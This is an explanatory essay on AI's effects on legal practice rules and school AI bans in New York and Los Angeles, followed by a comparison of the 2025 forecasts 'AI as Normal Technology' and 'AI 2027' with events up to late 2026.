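Curl and colleagues argue that even without these rules, cheaper legal work might not make it cheaper to win a case. A client's chance of winning depends on having better lawyers than the other side, and the other side can buy AI too.

A standard economic model of contests makes the argument precise. Suppose a case is worth V to whoever wins it, a unit of legal work costs c, and the two sides do x and y units. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the work, the first side's average gain is

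V · x/(x + y) − c · x

Each side adds work until one more unit costs as much as it is worth. When both face the same cost, they stop at

x = y = V/(4c)

Each side then spends c · x = V/4, whatever the value of c. If AI halves c, each side does twice as much work, spends the same as before and still wins half the time. Neither side would want to give up AI alone, because it would win only a third of the time against an opponent working at half its cost.

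Something like this may have happened when documents became digital. In *discovery*, the two sides in an American lawsuit exchange relevant documents. Software made each document cheaper to search, but there were many more documents, and lawyers could raise an opponent's costs by demanding too many or burying the useful ones among thousands of others. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties produced more than 1,000 pages for each page shown at trial. Large companies' average spending on major lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. The essay concedes that the evidence is too limited to show that digitisation was the cause.

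The argument is convincing for lawsuits between companies but weaker where one side has no help. A debt defendant who currently loses by default could gain a great deal from a competent reply, even if the collector also uses AI. A will has no opposing side, so the client could keep the whole saving. AI could therefore help most with simple problems that people now face alone, but the practice rules discourage organisations from offering that help.

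More replies would also mean more work for judges. Yonathan Arbel, a legal scholar cited by Curl and colleagues, roughly estimates that AI will increase litigation two- to fivefold. Moving all of America's $2.7 billion of civil legal aid to the federal courts, which cost $9.4 billion, would raise their capacity by at most 30 per cent. Judges could use AI themselves, and an early report suggests that it is helping Brazilian courts decide cases faster. Curl and colleagues oppose replacing human judges, partly on moral grounds, so some of the delay they predict would be a deliberate choice.

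### Checking what goes to court

Lawyers may use AI in their own work, but they remain responsible for the result. Under Rule 11 of the federal rules for civil cases, anyone who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal arguments have a proper basis. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed and then defended a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

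A lawyer can check whether a case exists in about a minute, and software can do it faster, so invented citations should be one of the easier AI errors to eliminate. But someone has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the argument. The duty to check therefore limits how much time AI can save, as the radiologist's signature does, but it doesn't restrict which tools lawyers use. People who represent themselves must also sign their filings, and they are much less likely to notice a mistake.

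### Restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

America's two largest school districts have restricted AI twice. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York City followed in January 2023, but by August 2023 both were moving towards allowing it, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). In March 2026 New York proposed leaving most decisions about pupils' use of AI to individual teachers. Parents objected so strongly that the district withdrew the plan.

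On 2 September 2026, both districts announced new restrictions for the school year. New York's moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, from classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade (about age 14). In high schools, up to 50,000 pupils may join small pilots, such as one that allows 15 minutes a week with a reading tool. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* lists exceptions, including for pupils with disabilities. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons but not to grade.

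The Los Angeles restrictions cover about 378,000 pupils of all ages. Previously, pupils aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship. A web filter now blocks AI sites and apps on the district's laptops and tablets. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the filter also works on a pupil's own device if the pupil signs in with a school account, but that otherwise nothing stops pupils from using AI for schoolwork on their own devices.

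AI features inside ordinary products are harder to block. Google's search engine displays AI-written summaries above its results, and Los Angeles at first only told pupils not to interact with them. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, tested Google's AI search features on 180 homework assignments, and the features completed every assignment. Los Angeles has since reportedly used another company's app to block the summaries.

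Google then made such blocking more disruptive. On 3 November it announced that AI would be off by default in its school products, but that schools that left it off would lose Google Search, according to CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools*. The change is due in January. *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) reports that Kelly Gonez, a Los Angeles school board member, called it an attempt to "hold school districts hostage". Districts that ban AI in their classrooms still depend on companies to offer products without it.

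### What 52 studies found

New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, justified the moratorium partly by saying he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits children in elementary or middle school, apart from research paid for by companies that stand to profit.

The best summary of that evidence is a Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, published in November 2026. It drew on a collection of 1,686 papers about AI in education, of which only 52, or about 3 per cent, provided strong evidence of cause and effect. Twenty of these came from an earlier review. A language model screened 868 newer papers to find the rest and passed 97 to human reviewers, who accepted 32. The model may have discarded some good studies, and most papers in the collection had not been peer reviewed.

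Students generally learned more when they used AI to understand new material than when they had it do the work, though neither kind of use helped consistently. One American study compared students' work on maths problems written as text, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with their work on problems based on graphs, which are harder to paste. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising the text problems. In supervised tests, they also did worse on those problems relative to the graph problems. This is strong evidence because it doesn't rely on students admitting to using AI.

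AI designed for teaching did better in some trials. American high school pupils who used an interactive AI tool outperformed pupils who used a digital textbook, immediately and several days later. In another American school study, AI produced no significant overall gain on a later test. The research does not yet show whether any gains last.

Mamdani is right that the evidence for young children is thin. Only five of the 28 new studies of student use took place in American schools, and the earlier review had none. But this doesn't show that carefully designed tools harm children. The findings support distinguishing tools that explain from tools that do the homework. New York does this in its high school pilots but not for younger pupils. The findings also give more reason for concern about teachers' use of AI than New York's policy might suggest. AI can save teachers time in planning lessons,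 but in newer research, giving teachers AI tools reduced pupils' motivation and, where teachers were weaker, their achievement.

### Use outside the rules

Many pupils were already using AI before the restrictions. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* reports a 2025 RAND survey in which 54 per cent of middle and high school students had used AI for school, and 53 per cent of English, maths and science teachers had used it in their teaching. One educator quoted in Education Week's *Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12* (2026) estimated that nearly all his students could already use Gemini on their phones.

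A ban reduces use only if pupils don't switch to their own devices. If a share s of their AI use takes place on school equipment and a fraction m of that moves to phones, total use falls by

s × (1 − m)

If 40 per cent of use is on school equipment, and half of that moves to pupils' phones while the rest stops, total use falls by 20 per cent. If all of it moves, total use stays the same, but the school's records show no use. Los Angeles can track app use on its own devices to the second, but has no such record of what pupils do on their phones.

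Economy for Everyone, a website that collects case studies, claims that 66 per cent of American teenagers use AI for schoolwork and that the share hardly differs between schools with and without bans. This is weak evidence, because the website relies on someone else's analysis of a University of Southern California survey. Schools may also have introduced bans because their pupils used AI heavily, which would hide any reduction the bans achieved.

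How much a ban reduces AI use probably depends more on students' age than on the ban's wording. A seven-year-old without a phone will use much less AI if the school removes it, while a 16-year-old can still use a chatbot for homework at home. New York's moratorium is therefore more likely to limit use than the Los Angeles restrictions, which are more likely to hide some of it. Even in Los Angeles, teachers can prevent most use during lessons, which may be enough to protect classroom practice.

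Clients can get around the legal rules in a similar way. The rules apply to whoever provides the advice, so a debt defendant can privately ask a general chatbot about a defence such as laches. A client with a simple problem can have a chatbot draft a document and pay a lawyer only to check it. So the rules may discourage a charity from building a tested tool for debt cases, while people get the same advice from a chatbot nobody has tested for that purpose.

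### Protecting the public or the profession

Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can give people time to shape a technology's effects. But they see bans on AI legal advice, like resistance to driverless cars, as protecting the status quo. Events in Utah give this view some support. Lawyers and business groups asked the state's supreme court to limit the experiment, although the regulator had received only 20 complaints.

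However, licensing lawyers makes sense because clients often can't tell good legal work from bad, even after the case is over, and a missed deadline can lead to someone losing their home. People who can't recognise bad advice won't complain about it, so 20 complaints are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. A better test would be for independent lawyers to grade a sample of the advice from AI tools and compare it with what those clients would otherwise have had, which for most debt defendants is no legal advice.

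The charge of protecting incumbents fits schools less well, because parents led much of the campaign and New York still lets teachers use AI. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group there, argues that restrictions push companies to remove their worst features (Klein, 2026, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*). Google's decision to turn AI off by default in its school products is some evidence for this, though the threat to withdraw Search weakens that evidence. Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford, told Klein that separating AI from other software would only get harder.

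Temporary rules are easier to defend if someone uses the time to gather evidence. New York's moratorium lasts a year, and an advisory group must report in April 2027. But the pilots are all in high schools, so they will provide little evidence about the younger children the moratorium covers. Unless the city also runs a small, supervised trial in the lower grades, it will know little more about those children when it decides whether to renew the ban than it did when it imposed it.

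## "AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027": two 2025 forecasts compared with events

In law and education, individuals took up AI freely while organisations held back. The two best-known AI forecasts of 2025, both published that April, disagree about who will set the pace of change. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that the organisations that adopt AI will. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few AI companies will, because they can use AI to build better AI.

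### From safety limits to decades

Narayanan and Kapoor begin with uses of AI in which mistakes do serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour, such as whether someone will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will behave in every situation. Their example is a tool made by the hospital software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. These passages appear in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critical reply from AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027.

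A model that can do a task once may not do it reliably, and a test may measure something other than the job. Narayanan writes in his slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

They argue that closing that gap takes experience from real use. As driverless cars improved, they could go on harder roads, which supplied better data for improving them further. This process took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, needed only hours because losing a practice game does no harm. New scientific and social knowledge often requires experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies shouldn't let AI developers scale those up quickly.

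Organisations then have to change how they work, as factories did after electrification. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect large economic effects to take decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. They call this their median outcome and give no probabilities. Their essay and slides contain several predictions that events could test:

- Slow diffusion will remain the norm in high-consequence tasks.
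- Generative AI will come to mediate most knowledge work, as the internet does now.
- Most human work will consist of telling AI what to do and keeping it under control.
- AI will far outperform people at only a few kinds of task, because most tasks "aren't like chess".
- AI research will become more automated gradually, without a single moment when AI begins to improve itself.

None of these has a date more precise than "decades", with one second-hand exception. A commenter in the forum thread *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan admitted he would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

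### From coding to superintelligence

AI 2027 tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and gives dates and numbers for its progress. In early 2026, OpenBrain's AI helps its researchers improve their algorithms 50 per cent faster, so they do in a week what would otherwise take a week and a half. By January 2027, a better model makes this work three times as fast as it would be without AI. In March, OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", which can do any programming task as well as the company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply.

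OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of this model, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Yet research goes only four times as fast as it would without AI, because extra programmers bring diminishing returns and other parts of research hold them up. The scenario therefore has bottlenecks too, but they matter less as the AI learns to choose research directions. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario but takes no credit for the forecast, summarizes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In his summary, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence in early 2028.

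In "AI 2027", governments react too late to keep up. Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model in February 2027. The American president is advised against nationalising the company and only adds security requirements to its contract.

The forecasters regarded 2027 as the most likely single year for AI to match people at everything, but their median estimates were later. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, so the theft of a model in some other month would be only weak evidence against the forecast. In a note to *AI 2027*, the team described their predictions up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the later ones, because the earlier predictions mostly extend existing trends. They thought the events of 2027 could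 plausibly happen five times faster or slower.

### The forecasters' own grades

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the forecast's numerical measures was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the forecast of $18 billion. Scores on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified were well behind, with the best model at 74.5 per cent in mid-2025 against a forecast of 85 per cent.

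"AI 2027" published a time-horizon curve that contained an error and showed much faster progress than a central run of the forecasters' 2025 model. Actual time horizons were on pace with that run, but advanced at only 66 per cent of the pace of the published curve.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of AI progress to between 70 and 90 per cent of the predicted pace. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI had sped up, because the graders had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, rated those early predictions more favourably, finding that the events forecast for August 2025 had happened in September, although it used a newer version of one of the tests.

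The forecasters' expected dates first moved later and then earlier again. The table shows medians, and the milestones differ.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI matches top humans at virtually everything | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | The same | 2030 | 2035 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |

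The first two rows come from Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by members of both teams, and the last comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland and his co-authors later concluded that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, which is close to the original story.

A simplified model from August shows how sensitive these dates are. Let u be the speed-up that AI gives programmers at leading companies, so that u = 1 means no help. Kokotajlo assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate, and that coding is fully automated once u reaches 20. If the present speed-up is u₀ and the doubling time is d months, the wait is

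d × log₂(19 / (u₀ − 1))

His median estimates of u₀ = 2 and d = 5 give a wait of 21 months, until about May 2028. A doubling time of 3.6 months, which he derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, brings the date forward to November 2027. If AI speeds programmers up by only 20 per cent, the upper figure he takes from METR's trial, the wait is 33 months. Programmers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up, so staff surveys are a weak basis for choosing between these dates.

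The August forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as technically possible and that no government slows it down. This makes them easier to calculate but less useful for settling the argument with Narayanan and Kapoor, who think such obstacles matter most.

### AI 2027 at the end of 2026

The next table compares some of AI 2027's predictions with events. The time-horizon figure comes from a central run of the 2025 model, and the others come from the scenario and the forecasters' account of it.

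| Prediction | Kind | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents impress in 2025 but struggle to win wide use | Deployment | Much as described | Right |
| Annual spending on data centres doubles to $400 billion in 2025 | Investment | Five companies spent over $400 billion, mostly on data centres | Right |
| The leading company has a public model trained with 10²⁷ operations by late 2025 | Capability | Probably no training run that large | Probably wrong |
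| The US military greatly expands its AI contracts in late 2026 | Deployment | $800 million of contracts in 2025 | Right, but early |
| China nationalises its AI research in mid-2026 | Institutions | No sign of it by August | Wrong |
| AI makes research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | Capability and use | About 1.8 times at Anthropic, very uncertain | Roughly right |
| Models complete three-week coding tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Capability | Probably under seven hours for public models | Far behind |
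| The leading company's revenue reaches $55 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Deployment | Ahead of forecast earlier in the year | Probably right |
| The job market for junior programmers is in turmoil by late 2026 | Deployment | Fewer jobs for young workers, but the cause is disputed | Too vague |
| Share prices rise 30% in 2026 | Economy | – | Due on 31 December |

The 1.8 figure counts only the part of Anthropic's acceleration that METR attributed to AI. AI 2027's figure covers only improvements in software, so the two are only roughly comparable. The revenue result relies on a comment in the newsletter Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the graders.

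The three working weeks forecast for coding tasks is 120 hours, about 18 times the roughly seven hours implied by METR's November results. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, models would need 15 more months to reach 120 hours. METR's newer tasks are harder, and companies may have better unreleased models, so the real delay may be shorter.

AI therefore seems to have sped up research about as much as predicted while handling much shorter tasks than predicted. It also used less computing power than predicted. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than a tenth of the figure in AI 2027 for OpenBrain's 2025 public model. The forecasters were right that better algorithms could drive progress, but wrong in important respects about how longer tasks would lead to faster research. They now give less weight to time horizons, partly because nobody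 knows what horizon would amount to full automation of coding.

AI 2027's predictions about institutions have done worse than its predictions about money. It was wrong about China, and the August review lists public attention to AI as the biggest numerical miss, though the graders suspect that they chose a poor survey to measure it. They also doubt that leading companies have reached the level of security that OpenBrain has by mid-2026 in the scenario. Multiplying every date by a single "pace" hides these differences. If research is nearly on schedule and governments are well behind, the result is perhaps more dangerous than the one in AI 2027, since there would be less oversight when AI research sped up.

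### Normal technology at the end of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are harder to score, because most have no date.

| Prediction or premise | Kind | Evidence to December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion stays slow in high-consequence tasks | Deployment | About half of American radiologists use no AI; driverless taxis serve 15 American cities | Right so far |
| Reliability lags behind capability | Capability | OpenAI's agents finish 35% of its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided | Right so far |
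| AI far outperforms people at only a few kinds of task | Capability | Large leads in simulated diagnosis; a wave of mathematical proofs | In doubt |
| Automation of AI research is gradual | Capability and use | A speed-up, but no sudden break | Right so far, but fits both forecasts |
| Generative AI mediates most knowledge work | Deployment | American employees used it for 1.8 hours a week in late 2025 | No date |
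| Most work becomes specifying tasks and controlling AI | Deployment | Early signs among programmers | No date |
| Transformation takes decades | Deployment | Small gains reported by firms | Not due |

"AI as Normal Technology" has been accurate about deployment but less accurate about capability. Diagnosis fits its view of capability least well. Microsoft's system far outperformed general physicians on very hard simulated cases, even though diagnosis might have seemed similar to medical research, which Narayanan's slides use as an example of work limited by existing human knowledge. The result doesn't show that the system would outperform physicians in a clinic, but the gap is large enough to make the claim that "most tasks aren't like chess" look too confident.

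The personal assistant that would have changed Narayanan's mind has probably not arrived. None of the models Hong tried on Epoch AI's own work was good enough to pass for an employee. But "fairly general" and "works out of the box" are vague enough that people could disagree for years about whether such an assistant has arrived.

Two years of events can't show which forecast is right, because both sides expected similar things in the short run. In July 2025 three of the people behind the joint statement spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Both teams thought AI could match human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still sometimes failed to book a flight to Paris. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology only until it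 could do virtually everything people can.

They also agreed in November 2025, wrongly as it turned out, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Six months later an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Mathematics is arguably not a science, but even the people who expected the fastest progress did not foresee how soon AI would produce important new knowledge.

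### Impatient users and cautious institutions

The AI 2027 team's first objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor focused on the wrong users. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can consult ChatGPT immediately. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Because a language model takes instructions in ordinary language, it can fit into existing work much as a paralegal or a junior member of staff would. On this view, the boldest users set the speed of adoption, and workplaces don't have to be rebuilt for AI as factories were for earlier technology.

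Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate part of this by looking at how intensively people use the technology. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, compared with 20 per cent who had a personal computer after three years. But a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and most people used AI only occasionally. The AI 2027 team reply that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since people spend only minutes a week on Amazon. That is a good point about single decisions, but it works less well for the economy, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still sees about as many patients, and the hospital still employs as many doctors.

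Users' habits can slow the adoption even of software that needs no installation. In a conversation reported by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan pointed to users who complained about losing GPT-4's "personality", which he called "a whole new switching cost".

However, the AI 2027 argument doesn't depend on most of these users. Its key adopters are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated and know how to use their own products, so the obstacles found in hospitals hardly apply to them. This is the most important reply to the surveys of ordinary firms. Those surveys can show that AI has not yet changed the economy, but not whether it is about to change AI research.

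A second objection is that people learn from much less experience than AI does. Driverless cars needed two decades, but a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, sometimes after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. The AI 2027 team conclude that today's AI learns inefficiently, and that nobody has shown that future AI must. They are probably right about learning, but a driverless-car company also has to show that its whole fleet is safe, which can take hundreds of millions of miles, while a teenager only has to pass a short test. Even if its AI learned faster, the company would still have to cover much of that distance or persuade regulators to accept other evidence.

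Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on a small sample of earlier technologies, such as electricity and the internet, none of which could write software or do research. In their defence, they say in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that they are stating a worldview and can't be certain of their predictions. A critical post, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that they still defend particular propositions, and that these understate AI's impact. The criticism is fair, but *AI 2027* has no historical sample at all. Kokotajlo and his colleagues compare their task to predicting a third world war, but say AI is "an even larger departure from past case studies".

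### Would advanced AI end bureaucracy?

Fast AI research would change the wider world quickly only if slow institutions did not delay the use of its products. The AI 2027 team expect superintelligence to reduce these delays too, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, doubt that any technology could free a society from the limits of bureaucracy. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they describe language models as remarkably good statistical models of human language, which people can set up to produce something loosely like reasoning. They treat this as a real new force, but are unimpressed by stories of "omniscient bureaucracies of terror or wonder" and expect messier and more varied futures. Farrell had earlier compared the same approach with both 2025 forecasts in a talk to Italian political scientists,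 published in Programmable Mutter as *Understanding AI as a social technology*.

A benefits office shows why more intelligence might not be enough. The office has to sort thousands of different people into categories, such as "income below the limit", so that it can treat similar people alike. An AI system could read an applicant's entire bank record, where a clerk reads one form. But somebody would still have to decide whether a gift from a parent counts as income, and applicants would change how they received money once they knew the answer. Reading bank records better can't by itself settle disputes about what the rule should be.

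This argument is more convincing against the idea that AI will be omniscient than against the idea that it will bring rapid change. If AI cut the wait for a decision from three months to a day, applicants would notice a big difference even if the categories stayed crude. "Loosely" also understates reasoning that now produces proofs a computer can check line by line. Farrell and Shalizi give good reasons to expect institutions to still matter after AI becomes very capable, but they don't give good reasons to expect institutions to change slowly.

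### What the 2026 restatement changed

In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), and restated their position. They call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology, but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI improves. They want to keep institutions stable while seriously reforming them, and to build many defences against AI risks, with an emphasis on society's resilience.

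Kapoor and his co-authors place themselves on a chart of how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. "Technological determinists" take only the potential seriously. This group includes AI executives who expect a century of progress in a few years, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. People in the opposite corner understand the bottlenecks well but treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and his co-authors want to take both seriously. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they would ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing, and how regulators might have to change.

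Much of this clarifies the 2025 claim. The original essay already counted electricity and the internet as both transformative and normal, and Narayanan's slides urged governments to promote diffusion. The word "normal" misled many readers. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in the two authors' newsletter, suggests that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

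However, Narayanan and Kapoor now pay more attention to the possibility of AI improving itself. In 2025 they argued that the need to learn from real use would slow the development of useful AI. They said little about self-improvement because they thought outside obstacles would stop it from leading to superintelligence, though they conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved it. In the new statement, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and put measuring progress towards self-improvement first on their research agenda. They still doubt that AI can do open-ended research, but now consider the question urgent enough to test regularly.

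The restatement's four principles also leave out the 2025 forecast that transformation would take "decades", which makes the position easier to defend and harder to test. If AI transformed the economy by 2035, and slow-moving organisations were the main source of delay, the 2025 forecast would be wrong but the 2026 restatement would still be right.
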